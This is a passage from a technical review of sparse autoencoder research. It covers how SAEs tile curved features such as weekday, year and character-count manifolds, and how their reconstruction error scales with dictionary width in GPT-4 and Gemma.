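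An SAE can save an active latent by spacing more latents around the circle and using only the nearest. If that latent's direction is an angle *δ* away from the point, its best value is cos *δ* and the squared error is sin²*δ*. With *N* evenly spaced latents, the average error is

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right)$$

The variance of the circle is 1, so this is also the FVU. Adding latents helps even when two can be active at once. The two latents on either side of a point can reconstruct it exactly, and the sum of their values, which the L1 penalty measures, is smaller when they are closer to the point. This sum averages tan(π/*N*) divided by π/*N*.

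| Latents on the circle | FVU with one active | L1 penalty with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

Covering a curve in this way is called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a smaller arc, and the total loss fell slightly each time. They worry that SAEs could use latents to tile common curved features instead of representing rarer features.

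The tiling stopped when the points varied in length as well as angle, as they would if the feature were stronger on some tokens than on others. With lengths between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because each latent has a fixed threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction when the point has length 1, within 63 degrees at length 2, and never at length 0.5, so thresholds that tile the circle at one length fail at another. TopK should not have this problem, because it ranks the latents against each other and lengthening an activation raises all the readings in proportion (apart from biases). Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

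In this example, a latent for one of the 24 arcs fires on about a twenty-fourth of the tokens that have the feature, so its low density reflects how the SAE divided the circle. Nothing about the circle favors one starting point for the arcs over another, which may be one reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

### Days, months and years

Language models represent some features as circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that cannot be split into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are either independent, like latitude and longitude, or never present together, like two breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible because, whichever axes one chooses, its coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero almost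 everywhere.

Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so they measured how closely each candidate did. They reasoned that latents tiling the same feature should point in similar directions, so they grouped the latents of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the measures. The reconstructed activations lay in calendar order around a circle. Another direction tracked the feature's strength, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

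To find out whether language models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a map from the activation's top five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to another day's point on that circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, so a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them.

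A circular arrangement of the seven days of the week is consistent with one-dimensional features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks arranged five rare features in a pentagon because they were seldom present together, and two days of the week seldom share a token. An SAE could give each day its own latent and reconstruct all seven points exactly with one latent active at a time. However, rare co-occurrence does not explain why the days are in calendar order.

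Olah suggested in Anthropic's 2024 notes that a continuous feature would place midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral 7B. Phrases that put an event very early on a day moved its point towards the previous day, and phrases that put it very late moved the point towards the next. But adding a weak Sunday feature to a strong Monday one would also give a point between the two days, so the result favours a continuous feature but doesn't rule out two ordinary ones.

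Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They could not tell whether such features are uncommon, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them.

### Why a feature might bend

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a reason why a language model might use more dimensions than a feature seems to need. Suppose a feature's value *z* runs from 0 to 1. If the model stores only *z*, a linear readout in a later layer can rise or fall with *z* but cannot respond most strongly to the middle of the range. If the model also stores *z*², a linear readout can compute *z* − *z*², which is 0 at both ends and ¼ in the middle. The stored values then lie on the curve (*z*, *z*²) in two dimensions. Storing each further power of *z* lets later layers compute more functions and makes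 the curve bend into another dimension.

This argument is about what would be useful, and Modell and colleagues treat it as a working hypothesis. They also derived a testable prediction about distances. Suppose the cosine similarity between the representations of two nearby values is 1 − *cd*², where *d* is the distance between the values and *c* is a constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is 2*cd*². Adding up small steps, the length of any stretch of the curve is √(2*c*) times the corresponding distance along the feature's values.

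They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, using activations reconstructed from the relevant SAE latents. The years appeared along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they were not evenly spaced. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better than differences in the year itself, with a correlation of 0.99. They chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. On this log scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901.

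The result is good evidence that position on the curve is meaningful, but weaker evidence for the particular scale, which the researchers chose after the evenly spaced one had failed. Their other examples, dates and colours, came from a model that produces vectors for whole texts. To get the fit there, they had to project the vectors onto a few principal components, and the components they left out often had clear structure too.

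### Counting characters

The most detailed example comes from a larger language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model must predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model does this by wrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looking for its count of the characters so far in the line.

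A linear regression on the activation after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the activations for different counts do not lie along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to explain 95% of the variance.

They had found the curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents span several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents responded to the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and latents for higher counts had wider ranges. Two or three were active at a time. Together the ten closely reconstructed the average curve, though the reconstruction had mild kinks near each latent's direction.

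The model uses this curve. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace greatly raised the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a prompt where the line had reached 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with that of another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the swap was limited to the six dimensions. The model represents line width on a similar curve. Attention heads rotate one curve to align with the other at an offset, which produces a strong signal when the count and the width differ by a particular amount.

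Every token in such text has a character count, so the variable is dense. If about two of ten latents are active at a time, each is active on about a fifth of tokens. With finer tiling, all of them would fall below the 10% threshold for dense latents.

Gurnee and colleagues see the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one representation. The latents were easier to discover, but the curve made the comparison with the line width easier to understand. They warn that studying curves directly takes researchers a lot of time and works best for variables they already know how to measure.

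### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked what an SAE does in general with features like these. They assume that the language model can use many manifolds (curves or surfaces), and that each activation is a sum of points from a few of them, one point per manifold. Each manifold lies in its own small flat subspace. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs a two-dimensional subspace.

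An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the dimension of the subspace containing the manifold, reconstructs every point. In tiling, different latents reconstruct different parts. A tiled manifold is shattered if the latents divide it into parts with little overlap, and diluted if many redundant latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole.

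| Regime | Latents per manifold | How they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | Together, on every point |
| Shattering | Many more | Each on its own part, rarely together |
| Dilution | Many more | In overlapping groups |

#### The recovery theorem

Their theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that a manifold's subspace has *k* dimensions, that *k* of the dictionary's directions span it exactly, and that every two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2*k* − 1). This coherence bound also makes sparse codes unique. If the reconstruction error is also small, an idealized sparse decoder needs only those *k* latents to represent the manifold, up to an error of about the same size.

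The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right group, so it does not show that training will find one. It also applies poorly to a full circle. Latents cannot be negative, so two perpendicular latents cover only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Covering the whole circle takes at least three directions in the plane, and any three such directions include two that overlap by at least ½, which exceeds the theorem's limit of ⅓ for *k* = 2.

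#### Synthetic manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues then built synthetic data from known manifolds. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and made each example by summing points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million examples, varying *k* from 3 to 25. At low *k*, unrelated manifolds shared latents and the SAEs broke each manifold into fragments. At intermediate *k*, compact groups of latents captured the manifolds. At high *k*, many redundant latents fired on each point.

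Capture, scored by how well a few latents reconstructed each manifold, was best near *k* = 4. This is surprising because the 48 manifolds have subspaces of 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four manifolds has about ten coordinates. A separate analysis of which latents fire together gave the clearest groups at *k* between about 8 and 16. The evidence that an intermediate regime exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for which values of *k* it covers.

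#### SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and tested them on prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, age, colour or year. For each concept, they ranked the latents by how much of its variance each explained and reconstructed the activations from the top-ranked ones. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents used exceeded the dimension of the concept's subspace, then levelled off. They conclude that these SAEs are in the diluted regime.

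The individual latents resembled tiles, each covering part of a feature's shape. For days of the week, different latents dominated near different days. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. A latent that fires on 1907, 1917 and 1927 makes sense as one coordinate of a helix but is hard to interpret as a point on a timeline.

They also steered the model along the curves. They grouped the activations for a concept into 5 to 10 bins, calculated the centre of each, and moved an activation in small steps from one centre to the next. As it moved along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. The steering used principal components rather than SAE latents, so it shows that the model uses these directions but not that the SAE has captured them. Steering along one path also can't show whether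 a straight path through the same subspace would work as well.

#### Finding the groups

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

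$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers *h*ᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is zero exactly when latents *i* and *j* are independent given all the others. If two latents fire together only because a third drives both, their activity is correlated but their coupling is zero. Captured manifolds give positive couplings, shattered ones give negative couplings, and diluted ones give a mixture. Grouping latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, can therefore find all three kinds of manifold.

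They compared this with four other measures on colours, days and temperature, taking the three most relevant latents for each. Couplings and the probability of firing together separated the concepts best. The cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, failed to separate them. Latents that capture a subspace may be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. The comparison covered only nine latents.

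When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

### Features coded by magnitude

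Linear methods can read the curves described so far. The clearest counterexample to linear readout comes from recurrent networks. These process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The smallest network, whose vector had 48 numbers, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

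Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they searched for such subspaces, replaced one position's contents with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network then output the altered sequence. They repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both worked in large networks and failed in the smallest:

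| Size of the vector | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column reports a test of a different idea. In the smallest networks, a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position sets the length of its vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads the largest layer, removes it, then reads the next.

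An example with two tokens shows why linear readouts fail. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the three positions have scales of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(1,0) = (1.1,\ 0.3)$$

The larger number belongs to A, so the first token is A. Subtracting its vector leaves (0.1, 0.3), so the second token is B. Subtracting B's vector leaves (0.1, 0), so the third is A. But no linear readout can find the second token directly. The two numbers always add up to 1.4, so a linear readout amounts to a threshold on the first number. Across the eight possible sequences, the second token is B when that number is 0 or 0.1, A at 0.3 or 0.4, B at 1 or 1.1, and A at 1.3 or 1.4, so no single threshold separates A from B.

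The activation here is still a sum of vectors, but each vector's length encodes position, which breaks the assumption that a longer vector means a stronger feature. An SAE trained on such activations could reconstruct them well by learning a latent for each token, but it would have no latent for "B in second place".

The evidence for the onion code in small networks is that the magnitude intervention works where the linear ones fail. Its accuracy for the network of size 64 fell from 87% to 21% when the learned scales were fixed. Probes for decoding the whole sequence at once also failed in the small networks, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded. The intervention's success in large networks is weaker evidence for the code, because those networks also have separate subspaces for each position.

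These networks are not language models, and the code works only for tokens that the network reads back in a fixed order. But it needs far fewer directions, because the network has to distinguish 30 tokens at different scales instead of nearly 300 combinations of token and position. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models face similar pressure to save space, but they did not test any. The result refutes the claim that all neural networks represent everything linearly, but leaves open whether language models use such codes.

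### A sparse sum of subspaces

Olah's defence of the linear representation hypothesis is that curved features can satisfy it, provided that they add to other features and that their vectors only get longer as they get stronger. A change in a feature's value then has to be a change of angle. The cones that Engels and colleagues found for days and months fit this description, with strength as the radius and the day as the angle. In the notation of the assumed model, the only change is that each direction now depends on the feature's value *θ*ᵢ:

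$$x = b + \sum_i a_i\, f_i(\theta_i) + \varepsilon$$

Each *f*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ) stays within a small subspace for feature *i*, and only a few *a*ᵢ are above zero. Engels and colleagues accept this version. Onion codes violate it because changing a vector's length changes its meaning.

The defence keeps additivity and the sparsity of features. It also explains why one-dimensional methods so often work. Any single value of a curved feature, such as Tuesday, has its own direction, so researchers can probe for it or steer towards it. But Olah notes that none of these directions is special, and that counting each one as a feature would produce infinitely many features.

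Multidimensional and curved features are a bigger problem for SAEs than for the hypothesis. Several latents may be fragments of one feature, so the dictionary is not a list of features and L0 counts fragments. A latent's value may measure position on a curve instead of strength. The theorems on recovering sparse codes assume one fixed direction per feature, so they do not establish which fragments an SAE will learn. Olah also warns against treating the small components of a curve as noise, since they may help keep its values distinguishable. If so, an SAE that reconstructs only the main shape would have a low FVU but still lose something the model needs.

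Activations are less sparse when each feature occupies a larger subspace. Suppose 60 features are present on a token in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. If each feature has one dimension, together they occupy under 3% of the space. If each has six, like the character count, they occupy 16%, and an SAE that gave every coordinate its own latent would need 360 active latents, several times the L0 of typical Gemma Scope SAEs. If each has 38, they would fill almost the whole space, and a sum of a few features would no longer be a sparse description of the activation. The known examples have between two and six important dimensions, but researchers found most of them by looking for simple shapes in a few principal components, which favours small subspaces.

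## How error falls as the dictionary grows

A wider SAE can represent more features, or cover curved ones more finely, so its error falls. How fast it falls is evidence about what activations contain. If activations were sums of a few thousand features, each lying along a single direction, the error would drop to almost nothing once the dictionary had a latent for each. Measured errors instead fall slowly, even in dictionaries with millions of latents, and the curves that researchers fit to them level off well above zero.

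### The law fitted to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted the error as a function of the number of latents, *n*, and the number active on each token, *k*:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

*L* is the FVU. The term with *n* is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The exponent *α*(*k*) determines how fast it shrinks, and *A*(*k*) determines its overall size. *B*(*k*) is the floor, the error that the formula leaves however wide the dictionary becomes. Their fit gives

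$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

At *k* = 50, *A* is 1.68, *α* is 0.181 and *B* is 0.19. Doubling the width then multiplies the reducible error by 2<sup>−0.181</sup>, or 0.88, a cut of about 12%. Halving it takes a dictionary 2<sup>1/0.181</sup>, or about 46, times as wide. The formula predicts these errors:

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total FVU |
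|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

A dictionary 128 times as wide therefore removes only 30% of the total error. Widening the dictionary helps more when more latents can be active. Halving the reducible error takes 71 times the width at *k* = 32, but 23 times at *k* = 128. However, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18. If the floor existed mainly because *k* was too small for the number of features present, quadrupling *k* should probably have lowered it more.

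The law holds only for small *k*, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the number of dimensions. It also describes SAEs trained until their error stopped improving, which took a number of tokens that grew roughly as *n*<sup>0.65</sup>. Gao and colleagues could not train their SAE with 16 million latents for that long. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that SAE's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although by the usual measure the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

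The fit covers a single layer. Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error at the same *k*, and their errors fell more slowly as latents were added.

Since a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything, *B* is best read as the part of the error that falls too slowly to notice over the widths tested. The possible explanations for the slow fall and the apparent floor are rare features, noise-like structure and curvature.

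### Rare features, learned in order of frequency

The explanation most favourable to SAEs is that activations really are sparse sums, but of an enormous number of features, most of them very rare. Michaud and colleagues show how this produces a power law. Suppose that feature *i* is present on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens, always with strength 1, so that one latent can reconstruct it. The best dictionary with *N* latents then represents the *N* most common features, and the rest go into the error. If frequencies fall with rank as

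$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

then adding up the frequencies of all the features beyond rank *N* gives an error proportional to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. Under this account, the 0.181 from GPT-4 means that a feature's frequency falls as its rank to the power 1.181. That is slightly steeper than Zipf's law for words, in which frequency is proportional to one over rank. A million latents would then miss about 7% of all feature occurrences, and ten million would still miss about 5%.

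Anthropic's researchers found something like this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data. But a long tail of rare features does not create an error floor, because the share missed keeps shrinking towards zero as the dictionary grows. If there were a finite number of features, the error would drop away once the dictionary included them all.

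A feature count that keeps rising as SAEs get wider does not prove that they are finding new rare features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted the features that SAEs found in small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three tasks that needed a known, limited number of features. As the dictionary grew from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons, the count levelled off if the L1 penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing throughout because the SAE was splitting single features into spurious fragments.

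### Structure that sparse codes handle badly

Gao and colleagues expected the less structured parts of activations to have smaller exponents, which would help explain the floor. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with *k* = 32 and found an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations, which have the same number of dimensions. At these exponents, doubling the dictionary cuts the error by 3% for the noise and 16% for the activations.

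If activations were a mixture of structure and noise, the total error would look like a power law with a floor. When the dictionary grows from 16,000 latents to 16 million, the error on the structured part falls by 84% but the error on the noise falls by only 24%, so fitting a curve to the total error would count most of the noise as a constant. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found to be roughly constant across dictionary widths in Gemma's middle layers would also look like a floor, whatever its cause.

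This account is a problem for the sparse model only if the unstructured part is information spread evenly over many directions rather than noise that the language model ignores. The scaling curve is the same in both cases.

### Latents that accumulate on common features

Curved features can also slow the fall, because an SAE can keep reducing its loss by tiling a feature it has already found. Michaud and colleagues analysed this by adapting a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks in general. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and points within that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are at right angles. The loss then splits into one term per feature:

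$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of latents the SAE uses for feature *i*, and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the loss, including the sparsity penalty, on that feature when it is present. Training amounts to choosing the *n*ᵢ that minimise the sum. For a simple on-off feature, *L*ᵢ drops at the first latent and then stays constant. For a curved feature it may keep falling, and the model assumes it falls as *n*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

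Suppose every feature has the same *β*. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot help, so the last latent spent on each feature must bring the same gain:

$$p_i\,\beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

Let *D* be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them gets about one, so

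$$n_i \approx \left(\frac{D}{i}\right)^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad N \approx \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(\frac{D}{i}\right)^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If *α* is smaller than *β*, the power is below 1, so the many features near rank *D* dominate the sum and *N* grows in proportion to *D*. If *β* is smaller than *α*, the power is above 1, so the few most common features dominate the sum.

| | *α* < *β* | *β* < *α* |
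|---|---|---|
| Where most new latents go | To new features | To common features already found |
| Number of features found | Proportional to *N* | Proportional to *N*<sup>(1+*β*)/(1+*α*)</sup> |
| Loss | Proportional to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup> | Proportional to *N*<sup>−*β*</sup> |

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, for example, the number of features found grows as *N*<sup>0.7</sup>, and 100 million latents represent only about 190,000 features. The loss follows a power law in both regimes, so a slow fall in loss could mean either that the SAE is learning rarer features or that it is tiling common ones with more latents.

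A single curved feature can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was curved and all the others were on-off, with *α* = 0.5. When *β* was much smaller than *α*, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and about 97% of the latents went to the curved feature. Balancing the gains reproduces these numbers if *β* is 0.05. The 97-millionth latent on the curved feature then reduces the error very little each time the feature is active, but that feature is about 5 billion times as common as the one ranked 3 millionth.

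#### Are real SAEs in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows *α* or *β* for a language model. To estimate *β*, they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and for spheres of six to eight dimensions they measured a *β* of about 0.05.

They estimated *α* from how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, the firing rate fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other, which they took to suggest an *α* of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because frequency in their model falls as rank to the power −(1 + *α*), so these slopes would make *α* −0.26 and −0.43. A negative *α* is impossible for an infinite list of features, because the average token would then contain infinitely many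 of them. The firing rates of such small dictionaries are probably weak evidence about the tail, and tiling also distorts them.

Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, borrows the exponents that describe how language models improve as they grow. These are 0.07 and 0.34 in two well-known studies. Both are above 0.05, so if real features were hollow spheres, SAEs would be in the bad regime.

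In toy experiments, SAEs stop tiling a feature when its strength varies, as it does for days and months, which makes *β* effectively infinite. This is the best argument against tiling, but the law for GPT-4 comes from TopK SAEs, which might keep tiling.

Michaud and colleagues also checked directly for crowding, since latents that tile a curve finely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE whose close pairs they examined, each of these neighbours was dead, meaning that it did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, so the SAE may have begun to tile a feature there and then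 stopped.

This is good evidence against heavy tiling of curves and other features with very few dimensions. It is weaker evidence against tiling of features with more dimensions. A thousand directions spread over a sphere in eight dimensions typically have nearest neighbours with a similarity below 0.9, so this check would not detect them.

### Does geometry predict the fall?

Gao and colleagues found that the error in GPT-2 small rises from layer to layer until near the end of the model, so a law fitted at one layer may not hold at others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs to fit the law at every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). They then tested whether the shape of the cloud of activations at a layer predicts how fast error falls there.

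Most layers have SAEs of only two widths: 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger. Two widths cannot reveal a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted a law without one. At a given sparsity, the exponent is then just the slope between the two points:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln L_{\text{narrow}} - \ln L_{\text{wide}}}{\ln n_{\text{wide}} - \ln n_{\text{narrow}}}$$

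At *k* = 50 the exponent was high in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, and peaked again about five-sixths of the way through the model. Zaher and colleagues point out that this peak is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent of 0.181 at the same relative depth. However, the GPT-4 exponent comes from a fit with a floor, which makes the match less impressive. When Zaher and colleagues allowed a floor at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponents were 0.38–0.40, about twice the GPT-4 value.

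#### Measuring the shape

Zaher and colleagues computed four measures of shape from 50,000 activations per layer and measured the SAEs' errors on different documents. The two most important shape measures are intrinsic dimension and curvature.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions you can move in while staying within the cloud of points. The estimate uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, which is a half on a curve and about one in a million in 20 dimensions.

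To measure curvature, they fitted one plane to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another of the same dimension to its 200 nearest, then recorded the share of the neighbours' variance that lay outside each plane. This share should grow as the neighbourhood widens if the surface is curved, and stay the same if it is flat.

Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent in both models, and more curved layers had smaller exponents. When Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer's exponent from a regression fitted to the other layers, curvature gave an R² of 0.87 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 for intrinsic dimension. A regression on curvature fitted to one model also predicted the exponents in the other, with an R² of at least 0.92 in both directions.

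Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so predicting a single missing layer is easy. A harder test leaves out a quarter of the layers in one block, along with the layer on either side, and uses error measured on a different collection of text. The table gives the R² for the missing layers, with negative values meaning that the prediction was worse than guessing the average:

| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
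|---|---|---|
| Best function of depth alone | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry therefore does better than a smooth trend across the layers, but the two are hard to separate completely. A flexible curve in depth, fitted to all the layers, left only 1.5% of the variance unexplained in the smaller model and 0.8% in the larger, and geometry could not predict the remainder. The measures of shape also rise and fall together, so the Gemma data cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

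#### Slow fall or high floor

Gemma Scope has enough dictionary widths to fit an error floor at six layers, three in each model. In both models, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature had higher floors. Three layers can be ordered six ways, so both models would match by chance about 1 time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

Adding a floor to the fits also changes the meaning of the main result. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but with a floor it hardly changed. A difference in floor height alone can produce this pattern. For example, if the reducible error is 0.20 at 16,000 latents and falls with an exponent of 0.39, it is 0.12 at 65,000. With a floor of 0.10, the total error falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and a fit without a floor gives an exponent of 0.24. With a floor of 0.35,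 the total error falls from 0.55 to 0.47, and the same fit gives only 0.12. Curvature thus seems to predict the height of the floor more than how fast the reducible error shrinks.

#### Is it curvature?

The curvature measure can give a positive value for a flat cloud of points, which bears on the choice between accounts. Thirty points can vary in at most 30 directions, so a 20-dimensional plane fitted to them captures most of their variance whatever shape the cloud has. If the neighbours differ only by independent noise in thousands of dimensions, such a plane captures about 83% of the variance for 30 neighbours but 55% for 200. The measure then gives a curvature of 0.28 even though the cloud is flat.

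Zaher and colleagues treat Gaussian noise as having no curvature and attribute its high error entirely to its many dimensions. But their measure would register noise as curved. It would probably do the same for sparse sums of straight features, because a point's closest neighbours are likely to share its active features, while more distant neighbours have other features active. The correlation in Gemma is therefore good evidence that the shape of the activations affects scaling, but it does not favour curvature over dense noise or a long tail of features as the explanation.

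#### Synthetic surfaces

To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 surfaces with known shapes in a space of 128 dimensions. Each began as a flat *d*-dimensional piece, with *d* between 4 and 16, which they bent by adding 256 random waves with an overall amplitude *a*. They chose *d* and *a* independently and left 13 surfaces flat as controls. They trained TopK SAEs on each surface with *k* = 32 and five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for all of them.

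The main analysis covers the 113 bent surfaces with at least seven dimensions. On surfaces with fewer dimensions, 32 active latents are enough to span both the flat directions and all the directions into which the surface first bends.

| Share of variation explained (R²) | Dimension alone | Bending alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the widest dictionary | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

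The rate at which the error falls depends mostly on the surface's intrinsic dimension, and the error remaining at 4,096 latents depends mostly on how much the surface bends. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002.

This is the cleanest evidence that curvature can cause lasting error, because the researchers set the amount of bending themselves. It does not validate the measure they used on Gemma, because this analysis did not use that measure. The data are also simpler than language-model activations. Each SAE could use all 32 active latents on a single surface, whereas a language model's SAE has to divide about 50 among all the features present on a token. This also made the flat surfaces easy to reconstruct, since they need only two latents per dimension, with at most one of each pair active.

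### Unequal training and the infinite limit

Error may fall slowly in Gemma partly because the wider SAEs were trained on too few tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, and those in between on 8 billion. If the *n*<sup>0.65</sup> rule for GPT-4 also held for Gemma, the widest SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens. The SAEs with 128,000 latents, which determine most of the exponents for Gemma 2 9B, would have needed about 15 billion, nearly twice as many as they were trained on. At the first two layers of that model, the wider SAE had a larger error than the narrower one.

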